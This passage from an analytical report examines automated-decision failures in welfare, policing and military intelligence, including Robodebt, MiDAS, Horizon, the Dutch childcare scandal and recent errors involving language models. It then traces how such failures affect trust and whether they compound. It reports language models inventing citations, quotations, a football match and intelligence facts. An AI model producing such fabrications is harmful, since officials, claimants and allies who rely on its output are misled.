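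The fault was in the rule officials had specified, which the software applied correctly. Averaging income works for someone whose pay never changes, but it can misstate the earnings of people on benefits, who often have irregular work. If they could not explain the difference between their averaged and reported income, the government could take the supposed overpayment from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

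Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each on average, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission later found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme*.

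Government lawyers raised the main problem before the scheme began, advising in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

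Holmes traced some of the pressure to politics. The government expected savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt, and Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". By early 2017 it was plain that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and Holmes concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. Instead, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, and Holmes called this an abuse of power.

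The appeals tribunal had also been finding against the department. In 431 cases from 2016 onwards, it was not satisfied that debts calculated by averaging were accurate, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled five times in 2017 that the method was unlawful. Rulings at that level were private, and an appeal would have made the cases public. The department did not appeal and kept averaging. A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 agreed with Carney, but officials never had it finalised.

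The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. In 2020 it agreed to cancel or refund the debts. It paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement. Documents that came to light through the Royal Commission then led to a second settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$548.5 million more, including costs. Many victims will get fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750, and those who can prove greater harm can claim more. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

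News reports usually put the total cost of redress at A$2.4 billion, but that overstates what the government paid out because it includes about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before collecting them. Even so, a measure meant to save A$1.7 billion cost the government a great deal.

Few officials have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed its decision after an independent review. The commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. One had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission, and the other had misled the ombudsman. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

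### MiDAS and Horizon

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The system applied fixed rules, one of which spread quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later did. It sent people questions about discrepancies, often through an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was up to four times the benefit in question, plus interest.

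The state later reviewed these fraud findings. About 85% of the roughly 40,000 that MiDAS made on its own were wrong, as were 44% of the roughly 22,600 that involved staff. The cases involving staff may have been clearer, so human review may not explain the whole difference.

In 1999, British post offices began using Horizon, ordinary accounting software built by Fujitsu. Bugs made money seem to vanish from branch accounts. The Post Office held branch managers liable for the losses, and prosecutors secured more than 900 convictions using Horizon evidence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody gave them reason to doubt it, and branch managers had no access to the records that could have raised that doubt. Many managers recalled that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having problems.

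Neither system learned from data, so these cases don't show how often an AI model will make mistakes, but they are better evidence of how institutions respond to mistakes. The Post Office defended Horizon for two decades partly because admitting the bugs would have cast doubt on its earlier prosecutions. An agency that has acted on thousands of AI recommendations would have a similar reason to defend its model.

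### Language models in public offices

The failures involving language models that came to light in 2025 and early 2026 were mostly smaller, and many concerned documents rather than decisions about individuals.

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health that cited at least seven studies that did not exist. Some of its web links contained markers typical of ChatGPT. Journalists found the false citations within days, and officials replaced them and blamed formatting.

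In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the software that automates penalties for jobseekers. The report contained made-up references and a false quotation from the court ruling in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, spotted the errors. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, issued a corrected report in October and refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000.

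The chatbot-invented football match in the West Midlands Police report had a more serious effect. It was one of the inaccurate statements that contributed to the home secretary declaring a loss of confidence in the chief constable, who retired in January 2026.

Early in 2025, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency used a language model to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported that it gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. It marked more than 2,000 for possible cancellation, and ProPublica found that the department had since ended at least two dozen of these. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them, so the tool may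 not have caused those cancellations.

NBC News reported in January 2026 that the US immigration enforcement agency's AI tool for sorting job applications had wrongly classed people as experienced police because their CVs contained the word "officer", as in "compliance officer". Some recruits then got a shorter training course and went to field offices before anyone noticed the error.

Robodebt made the same mistake every time, so one court case could show that a whole class of debts was unlawful, and the government could then find the affected people by searching for debts based on averaged income. A language model, however, might invent a fact in one case and handle the next hundred correctly, so winning one appeal would reveal little about anyone else's case.

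An auditor could still estimate how often the model was wrong by checking a random sample of its decisions. If 1% of the decisions contain an error, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the agency would have to recheck every decision to find every victim. It would also need to have kept the prompts and documents given to the model, because running the model again might give a different answer.

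Errors in automated decisions may be harder to catch than the quick corrections of 2025 suggest. The White House and Deloitte reports were public, and any reader could look up their references. But only the claimant is likely to read an agency's letter about a benefit claim, and a well-written explanation may persuade them that appealing is pointless. An agent that can stop a payment by itself would also give officials no chance to look at the decision first.

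Language models can also introduce errors into the courts that are supposed to correct mistakes. In July 2025 two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained false quotations and other errors. They later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools to help draft the rulings. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges acted within weeks. Someone appealing without a lawyer would be less likely to catch such an error. If the agency and the tribunal used similar models, they might also make the same mistake about the same claim.

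### What corrected the errors

| | Began | Ended | Main official finding | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | Mid-2000s | 2019–2020 | Parliamentary committee, December 2020 | Planned to finish in 2027 |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | Royal Commission, July 2023 | Due to finish in July 2028 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | August 2015 | State reviews, 2016–2017 | $20 million settlement, approved in 2024 |
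| Horizon | 1999 | Prosecutions largely ended by 2015 | High Court, December 2019 | Still under way |

Individual appeals were good at detecting errors but did little to stop them. Australia's tribunal identified the flaw in Robodebt early, yet the scheme continued for more than two years after Carney's first ruling. In the Netherlands, appeals were nearly useless as long as the highest administrative court, the Council of State, agreed with the tax authority's strict reading of the law. The Council later acknowledged that it had kept to that reading for too long.

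Public challenges that covered many cases at once worked better. In Britain, 555 former branch managers sued together and got access to internal records that none of them could have obtained alone. In Australia and the Netherlands, inquiries with the power to demand documents also obtained internal records, but only after the practices had ended. The inquiries established blame and increased compensation but prevented little of the original harm.

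APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes Holmes as finding it disheartening that Australia's ombudsman, privacy regulator and appeals tribunal had not hindered Robodebt. This seems a little harsh on the tribunal, which had ruled correctly many times but could not make the department change its policy.

Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this gap. They include publishing important first-level tribunal rulings, letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, and considering a body to audit automated decisions. Publication would probably have helped most with Robodebt, since lawyers could have cited Carney's rulings in other cases. The case for an audit body is stronger with language models, because their errors may not share a legal flaw that a court could find.

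Checking a sample of findings before sending the letters could have caught the worst failures. A clerk in Michigan who examined ten of MiDAS's fully automated findings at random would probably have found eight or nine of them wrong. The check would have taken a few hours, but somebody senior would then have had to be willing to stop the system.

We know about these cases because journalists, courts and opposition politicians were free to pursue them. A similar scheme in a country without that freedom might never become a scandal, so anyone judging from the known cases would probably overestimate how often such errors are exposed worldwide.

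### How far the state was destabilised

Only the Dutch scandal brought down a government, and even there the immediate effect was small. The cabinet resigned two months before a scheduled election and stayed on as caretaker. Eight days after resigning, it introduced a night-time curfew against Covid-19 with parliament's support. Rutte's party came first in the election, and the same four parties formed a new government in January 2022. This was the mildest grade of destabilisation, and the algorithm was at most a minor cause.

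The scandal continued to influence Dutch politics through ordinary elections. Pieter Omtzigt, one of the two members of parliament who had exposed it, founded a party that promised better government. It won 20 of the 150 seats in 2023 and lost them all in 2025.

Australia's governing coalition won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was still running, and the scheme did not bring down a government. Labor won in 2022 after promising a Royal Commission, as its ministers Shorten and Dreyfus noted when Holmes delivered her report. Voters had many other reasons to change the government, but the election helped bring the facts out. MiDAS embarrassed Michigan's government and cost the state money, but did not threaten the government's survival. In Britain, Parliament passed a law in May 2024 that overturned hundreds of Horizon convictions at once. This was an extraordinary step because courts normally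 quash convictions, but they had been too slow.

None of these cases led to organised violence, and in all of them people could still vote, sue and publish. Surveys and experiments are a better way to measure whether they did lasting damage to trust.

The Dutch state lost some of its ability to govern, though less visibly than when the cabinet fell. The benefits agency suspended intensive checks in 2020 and began to restart them only in 2025, and the government cannot say how much it loses to fraud and error, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). In June 2026 the Council of State found that the agency's decisions on parents' actual losses had completely stalled and that it was missing court deadlines on a large scale. Fines had not made the agency faster, so the Council stopped imposing them in these cases. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst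 Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*, a lower court refused to follow, arguing that without fines parents would have no means of making the agency obey a ruling.

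## How failures change trust

After a failure becomes public, citizens may avoid the agency responsible, operators may stop using a helpful system, and allies may doubt the intelligence they receive. A rival may refuse to believe that it was a failure. These reactions make up much of the fourth step in the chain from malfunction to instability. Researchers know most about how citizens react, because they can run experiments on them and statistics offices survey them regularly.

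### Whether one error casts doubt on other systems

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people who hear about one failure of government AI expect other government AI to fail too. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. In a typical study, participants read that a state had miscalculated people's benefits. Half read that an algorithm had made the error, and half read that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another state's algorithm or employee was to make mistakes in similar work.

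Participants were more inclined to expect mistakes from the second algorithm than from the second person. In a sample representative of the US population, the average ratings were 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person. This is a modest difference (Cohen's d = 0.35). A randomly chosen participant who had read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than one who had read about the person about 60% of the time. The gap was almost the same among people who worked or had trained in technology.

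This seems to be because people think algorithms are all much alike but know that people differ. This affected what participants said they would do. All ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | After an algorithm's error | After a person's error | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.27 |
| Reluctance to apply for family benefits | 3.97 | 2.93 | 0.55 |
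| Reluctance to use a consumer protection agency | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.52 |
| Trust in another police department | 2.52 | 4.02 | 1.13 |

The police result is the most striking but also the hardest to interpret. The 200 participants read about an error in preventing child abuse in one place, then rated a police department elsewhere that used either an algorithm or a person for such work. Every group read about an error before rating the department, so some of the gap may reflect an existing dislike of algorithms in police work. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this, because the expectation of further errors accounted for only about a quarter of the gap. All the studies measured intentions rather than behaviour, and someone who badly needs a benefit may apply even if they distrust the software.

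Participants no longer expected more mistakes from the second algorithm when they read that different contractors had built the states' algorithms, which had little in common. The same happened when they read that a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

Longoni and colleagues suggest that governments could use both messages to limit the damage from a failure, but the facts may not fully support either one. Many agencies now use the same few language models, and even models from different companies tend to make similar errors, so people who generalise from one system's failure to others are partly right. The participants also found human oversight reassuring without knowing whether it worked. Several people reviewed the target at Minab, but the strike still went ahead. According to the news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный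 отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), CNN found that the American command had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. An agency that advertises human review without making it effective may keep the public's trust for a while but lose more of it after the next failure.

People may be more forgiving of an AI system that fails than of a person who makes the same mistake. Longoni and colleagues cite research finding that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. An agency might therefore face less anger over an AI error than over a human one, while other agencies that use AI face more suspicion.

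### Dutch and Australian trust before and after the scandals

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had many victims, and the committee behind the second parliamentary inquiry thought the scandal had damaged trust. "A government that does not see people loses trust," the committee concluded, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Every year, Statistics Netherlands asks people aged 15 and over how much they trust various institutions. The table, from its *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*, gives the percentage with a fair or high degree of trust.

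| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 40.0 | 53.2 | 30.4 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Politicians | 30.0 | 39.7 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 21.2 |
| Civil servants | 46.3 | 49.7 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 47.1 |

The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but comparing trust in 2020 with trust in 2022 would exaggerate the scandal's effect, because people rallied behind their leaders at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Trust in parliament jumped from 44% in the first quarter of 2020 to 58% soon afterwards, according to NL Times (2023). It averaged 42% in 2021, still slightly above its 2019 level, and fell well below that level only in 2022. Remaining goodwill from the pandemic may have hidden some of the scandal's effect in 2021.

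The differences between institutions are also odd if the scandal was the main cause. Civil servants had demanded the money, yet by 2024 people trusted them slightly more than before the scandal. The highest administrative court had upheld the harsh rule for years, but almost 80% of people trusted the judiciary at the end of 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*. Parliament lost the most trust, although two of its members had done much to expose the scandal. People may hold politicians responsible for what officials and judges do, or most of the fall may have had other causes.

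Van der Meer and den Ridder (2025), in *Vertrouwen in de politiek* ("Trust in Politics"), a briefing for the Dutch parliament, give both explanations some weight. They argue that the childcare scandal and the state's treatment of people in Groningen, where gas extraction had caused earthquakes, hurt the idea of an impartial government. But politicians had also failed to deliver on housing, migration and nitrogen pollution, and from April 2021 political debate centred on quarrels between parties. They think small scandals cause only temporary dips in trust, but scandals do lasting harm when people come to see them as part of a wider pattern of injustice. If so, a single embarrassing AI error will usually be forgotten, but a series of similar errors might not be.

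The decline has affected how people vote. *Stable or variable distrust*, which uses 15 waves of a Dutch panel survey from 2008 to 2023, found that even short-term falls in trust made people more likely to vote for anti-establishment parties. Distrust also encourages protest, and more people in every age group joined demonstrations in 2025, according to Dutch News' *Trust in politics falling, more people joining protests* (2026). Both are legal ways to pressure a government. Van der Meer and den Ridder add that recent Dutch studies found no link between low trust and support for authoritarian leaders, or if anything the opposite. Research on whether falling trust endangers democracy was still at the working-paper stage in 2025, and suggested that it raises the risk of democratic erosion but also makes reform more likely.

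Australia's figures give even less support to the idea that one scandal drives national trust. In the Australian Election Study, which academics run after each federal election, the share of people who thought those in government could be trusted fell from 43% in 2007 to 26% in 2016, before most Robodebt letters went out. The share was 25% in 2019, while the scheme was still running, and 30% in 2022. Trust fell during years when both main parties kept replacing their own prime ministers, and rose after the pandemic and a change of government.

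National surveys could still miss serious damage to trust among the people directly affected. The 433,000 people who received unlawful Robodebt demands were under 2% of Australia's population, so even if all of them had lost all trust in the government, the national figure would have fallen by less than two percentage points.

### How far operators should trust a system

The aim is for soldiers, analysts and officials who use AI to have calibrated trust, relying on a system about as much as its accuracy justifies. Suppose software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and an analyst working alone gets 150 wrong. An analyst who accepts everything the software produces will make 50 errors. One who checks its output, catches half of its mistakes and overrules nothing correct will make 25, while one who refuses to use it will make 150.

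In this example, trusting the software too little does more harm than trusting it too much. That harm is harder to see because the extra 100 errors made by an analyst who rejects the software seem like an ordinary part of the job, while people see the software's 50 errors as failures of technology.

Too little trust in automated warnings has led to deaths. In 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill while approaching Guam, and 228 people died. The airport had software to warn controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but US aviation officials had restricted it because it raised too many false alarms. Investigators concluded that if the software had been working normally, it would have warned controllers about a minute before the crash.

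Seeing a system make an error can be enough to make people reject it, even when it performs better than a human. In research reviewed by Longoni and colleagues, people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser when they did not know how well either performed. After seeing both make mistakes, they lost more confidence in the algorithm. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

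One error should change an operator's mind more when the system has a short track record. If a system has been wrong once in 20 cases, another error in the next case raises its observed error rate from 5% to 9.5%. If it has been wrong 50 times in 1,000 cases, one more error raises the rate only to 5.1%. It is therefore reasonable to be harsh on a new system, as Stanislav Petrov was in 1983, but not to abandon an old one because of a single mistake. The exception is an error that reveals a fault common to many cases, such as one wrongly averaged Robodebt demand, which was good evidence against all the others.

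Some kinds of design seem to reduce the overreaction. Longoni and colleagues cite a study in which people lost no more confidence in an algorithm than in a person if the algorithm could learn from its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An armed force could let operators correct a system and then show them that their corrections had improved it.

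So far the US military shows little sign of rejecting AI after its failures. Maven's users doubled between January and September 2026, even though the Minab strike happened in February. But the number of users is a poor measure of trust when the department's leaders are pressing everyone to adopt AI, because a reluctant analyst may open the software every day and ignore what it produces.

### The senators' warning about allies

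In September 2026 the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, about the Minab strike and the false report on the Chinese ship. They warned that such errors could make the American public and international partners less confident in US intelligence and in the military action based on it, according to Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*. They wanted the inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to both cases and to look for others that had never become public, and they asked for more disclosure of the eventual findings.

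The letter is a prediction by opposition politicians a few weeks before an election, and the reported passages name no ally that had stopped sharing or using intelligence. It also describes both cases as AI failures, although the trouble at Minab began with an old database entry. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that in late October the senior Democrats on two House committees also raised concerns about President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. They asked for a closed-door briefing on matters such as document retention, supplier contracts and cybersecurity.

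Allies have good reason to worry, because they often receive a finished report without its sources and have to judge it by the sender's record. The false report on the Chinese ship had the standard format that military decision-makers are used to relying on, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

Suppose an ally receives 100 reports, 20 of which were written with help from AI, and two of those 20 are wrong. If the sender has labelled the AI-assisted reports, the ally can find both errors by rechecking only those 20. Without labels, it would have to recheck all 100 to be sure of finding both errors, or treat every report with more suspicion. Labelling would therefore protect confidence in the reports that people wrote without AI.

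The Iraq war of 2003 shows how long an ally's doubts can last. American and British leaders justified the invasion with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Ten years later, when the US government wanted to punish Syria for using chemical weapons, the British parliament voted 285 to 272 against taking part. Prime Minister David Cameron conceded during the debate that Iraq had poisoned public opinion. In early 2022 French and German officials doubted American warnings that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, partly because of Iraq. The warnings were right, which probably helped restore confidence in American intelligence.

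### What a state can show a rival

After a malfunction, a rival state wants to know that the act was unintended and will not happen again. After the false alarms of 1980, American engineers could trace the fault to a chip and replace it. When a neural network makes an error, its engineers may know what it did without knowing why. They can retrain it, but they may be unable to prove that the fault is gone.

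Fujimoto and Benz point out that methods for working out what happens inside a neural network do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept, whereas physical measurements of missiles do. Even an honest government that opened its records to a joint inquiry might therefore be unable to prove conclusively that the act was a malfunction. Its rival would have reason to prepare for either possibility, that the act was deliberate or that a weapon its owner does not understand is still operating nearby.

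Russia and the United States also have less practice at reassuring each other than they used to. New START, the treaty that limited their nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

A government in this position can still change its behaviour in ways a rival can see, such as by withdrawing the system from a disputed area until a crew can replace it. Withdrawal is more convincing than a statement because the government gives up a military advantage.

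It also helps if the explanation concerns what people did. In the Chinese newspaper article about the ship, Feng quotes Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, who warned of the risks when speed comes before verification. Shen could tell, without knowing how the chatbot worked, that nobody had checked its answer in time. The United States could address that failure with a new rule and tell China about the rule without revealing anything about its models.

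### Iran's denial over Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier, in response to the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Iranian investigators later reported that a missile crew had moved its launcher without realigning it properly, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. The operator took it for a hostile missile and fired without permission. Human error caused the shootdown and no AI was involved, so the case is evidence only of what happens when a government hides a mistake.

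For three days Iranian officials blamed a technical fault in the aircraft and dismissed reports of a missile. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said on 9 January that intelligence from several sources indicated an Iranian missile had brought the plane down, and videos of the strike spread online. On 11 January Iran admitted shooting down the plane.

Protests began that day at universities in Tehran and spread to other cities. Huge crowds had mourned Soleimani days earlier, but protesters called officials liars and demanded that Iran's supreme leader resign. Several presenters left state television. The security forces broke up the protests, and the government survived.

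We can't cleanly separate anger about the lie from anger about the shootdown, because the admission of 11 January confirmed both at once. Many people were already furious about the November 2019 crackdown, in which security forces killed hundreds of protesters. The slogans are the best evidence that the denial mattered in its own right.

Lying to conceal an AI failure can greatly increase the damage to trust, because it gives people reason to doubt everything the government tells them, as well as its competence. This would be especially harmful in a later crisis, when the government might need others to believe that an AI failure was an accident.

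Officials may still expect to lose less trust by concealing an error. Suppose that a government loses 10 units of trust if it admits an error and 40 if its cover-up is exposed. Concealment then looks better whenever the chance of exposure is below 25%. The Iranian officials should have known that exposure was almost certain, since the shootdown left wreckage, videos and foreign satellite data. A chatbot's error in a classified report leaves nothing for outsiders to find, so officials have more reason to hide it. But insiders may talk. CNN had four sources for its story about the Chinese ship. If 20 people know about an error and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, there is a 33% chance that at least one will.

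### Whether openness repairs trust

In experiments published in 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job interview with an accountant who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was of incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was of dishonesty. Denials did badly if evidence of guilt came out later. An AI error is usually a failure of competence, so promptly admitting it should work fairly well. If a government hides the error, people have reason to doubt its honesty, and an apology is then much less effective.

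Hospitals provide some practical evidence about the effects of admitting errors. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, but the results count against the fear that admitting errors leads to many more lawsuits.

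Openness can reduce uptake in the short term. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported experiments with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Clear information about a Covid-19 vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to be vaccinated. Publishing an AI system's error rate may similarly reduce people's willingness to use it while increasing their trust in the agency that runs it.

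Trust can also recover without special effort. Van der Meer and den Ridder note that Dutch trust in politics had always recovered from earlier falls, though they doubt it will this time unless politicians perform better. The Dutch public broadcaster NOS (2025) reports that a new cabinet briefly revived trust in 2024, when 44% of people trusted national politics. A year later that cabinet had collapsed and 68% had little or no trust, although a change of survey panel may explain part of the difference.

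Restoring trust to the highest possible level would be the wrong goal. Van der Meer and den Ridder note that the countries with the highest recorded trust include China, Qatar and Azerbaijan, where citizens have little power to hold a government to account. They see more danger in trust or distrust that does not depend on how a government behaves. Members of parliament and journalists were able to expose the childcare scandal because they did not take the tax authority at its word.

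## When failures build on each other and when they die out

The last step in the chain from malfunction to instability is a loop, which can be reinforcing or stabilising. An event in a reinforcing loop leads through a series of steps to more events of the same kind, while an event in a stabilising loop leads to fewer. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* uses this distinction to study how people come to depend on AI for hard decisions. Whether AI malfunctions could seriously destabilise a state depends partly on which kind of loop is stronger.

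### Loops that cause more failures

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into three groups. Some begin with conditions around the technology, such as competition that leads a company to release an untested model. Others begin with the technology and change its surroundings. For example, Kilian suggests that social media algorithms have contributed to political polarisation. The third group is harmful feedback loops, in which these causes keep strengthening each other. Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as the forces behind all three groups, and admits that what came first is a chicken-and-egg problem.

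One such loop starts when officials blame a person for a failure, as they often do. Replacing part of that person's job with software then looks like the obvious remedy, but the new software makes errors of its own, and fewer people remain who might notice them. Parts of this loop have already happened. After the Minab strike, some former officials blamed people, and Palantir built more software to check the intelligence behind targets. Kilian reports that disruptive intrusions into government networks have sped up the automation of cyber defence. But there is no documented case of the added automation causing another failure, and software like Palantir's might have prevented the one at Minab.

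There is better evidence that secrecy lets failures build on each other. The department behind Robodebt kept raising false debts while the tribunal rulings against it stayed private, and the Post Office defended Horizon while its helpline reportedly told branch managers that no one else was having problems. Both cases involved ordinary software. The closest evidence for AI comes from CNN's unnamed sources, who said that errors like the one about the Chinese ship had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Secrecy also weakens outside scrutiny. Kilian notes that journalists and watchdogs often lack the access or expertise to audit AI used in defence, and that classified systems and private partnerships make auditing harder.

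In a third loop, a rival state mistakes a malfunction for a hostile act and rushes its own systems into service with less testing, so they malfunction more often. Nobody has documented a complete example involving AI. The nearest case is the competition over computer chips. Kilian describes how China's policy of sharing civilian research with its army increased American distrust. The United States then restricted China's access to advanced chips, which encouraged a black market and faster Chinese efforts to make its own. This example supports the idea that distrust speeds up competition, but not that an accident can start the process, because every step was deliberate. In fact, after the false report about the ship, a Chinese state-run newspaper quoted analysts who wanted more cooperation.

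An error can also spread through records. If nobody withdraws a false report, an analyst or a chatbot may use it as a source for another report, which then looks like independent confirmation of the first. Kilian worries about a slower version, in which AI draws analysts' attention to certain patterns, their work on those patterns goes back into the data, and they gradually consider a narrower range of questions. This loop is still hypothetical. An intelligence agency could test it by counting how often new reports cite ones it has already withdrawn.

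### Loops that prevent more failures

Inquiries can lead to stricter rules, such as the wider trading pauses that US regulators introduced after the stock market crash of 2010. But inquiries often come late. The recommendations of the Royal Commission on Robodebt, for example, could only prevent similar failures in later schemes.

Public anger can also force a system to stop, which can replace one kind of failure with another. When the Dutch benefits agency suspended intensive checks, it protected parents from further wrongful demands but lost track of fraud and error.

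Maas and colleagues point out that accidents with an early military system can reduce armed forces' enthusiasm for it and slow its development, which they expect especially with advanced uses such as coordinated drone swarms. They also note that activists and governments have managed to restrict several weapons, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them on a large scale, so political opposition can succeed without a disaster. Even a disaster doesn't always slow adoption, since Maven kept spreading quickly after the Minab strike.

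### How many failures one failure causes

A simple model helps to compare the two kinds of loop. Suppose that each failure causes g further failures on average, after subtracting those that inquiries and halts prevent. The first failure causes g others, those cause g × g more, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

| Further failures caused by each failure (g) | Total failures, including the first |
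|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |

If g is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. A real series of failures would still end, perhaps because the government withdrew the system, and g would then fall.

Stabilising loops prevent the most failures when g is high. Suppose that secrecy adds 0.5 to g and hurried automation adds 0.4, so g is 0.9 and one failure leads to a total of ten, including the first. If an inspectorate learns enough from each failure to prevent 0.4 others, g falls to 0.5 and the total falls to two. In a system that began with a g of 0.5, the same inspectorate would only reduce the total from two to about 1.1.

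Because g is an average, a single case reveals little about it. If further failures occur at random and independently of each other, about 41% of failures will cause no others when g is 0.9, and about 42% of series will die out by chance even when g is 1.5. As far as anyone knows, the false report about the Chinese ship caused no further failures, but that could happen whether g is low or high.

The formula also leaves out time. At g = 0.9, about half of the ten failures will have happened after six rounds. Six rounds take six minutes if automated weapons respond to each other once a minute. In a welfare agency, where a round might take two years, they take 12 years, which gives courts and voters several chances to step in.

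Nobody has measured g for AI failures in any government or armed force. Kilian's diagram of the loops marks a link with a plus if one factor increases another and a minus if it reduces it. A loop of plus signs implies that g is above zero, but not that it is close to 1. Kilian also proposes an index of how fast AI is spreading, how far institutions have adopted it and come to depend on it, and how well policy is keeping up. The index could track conditions that might raise g, but Kilian acknowledges that it would not quantify any specific risk.

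Measuring g would be difficult even with full access to records, because failures can coincide without causing each other. If 20 agencies use the same flawed model, all of them may make the same error in one week. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly attributes the risk that diversification cannot remove in groups of AI agents to what the agents have in common. A researcher who assumed that the agencies' errors had caused one another would overestimate g. The agencies might then try to address secrecy and blame when they needed to replace the model.

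The Cold War provides some indirect evidence. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems from 1977 to 1984, or nearly three a week. None of them started a war. The checks must have stopped nearly all of these errors before the American response could alarm the Soviet Union. But the officers had a lot of practice with false alarms, which most users of a new AI system will not have.

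### Whether a failure could become a global catastrophe

A single failure that started a nuclear war would be a catastrophe even if g were low. This possibility is central to Maas and colleagues' argument about global catastrophic risk.

They doubt that autonomous weapons alone could reach their threshold of a million deaths in the near future, more because of limited production than cost. One estimate they discuss puts the price of an attack with 100,000 casualties at $40 million, assuming that drones cost $100 each, half of them fail, and delivery doubles the total. On production, they cite a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete, since Ukraine alone has made more than a million drones in a year. Their conclusion is still plausible for malfunctions, because a faulty swarm would have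 to kill a million people before anyone stopped it.

Maas and colleagues consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous. Few governments seem to want software to decide whether to launch, so indirect effects may matter more. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide or give them false information. It could also fail in a system that nuclear forces rely on, such as an electricity grid. According to one estimate they cite, even a limited nuclear war could reduce American and Chinese maize and wheat harvests by 20% to 40% in the first five years, putting up to two billion people at risk of starvation. Scientists disagree about how severe these effects would be.

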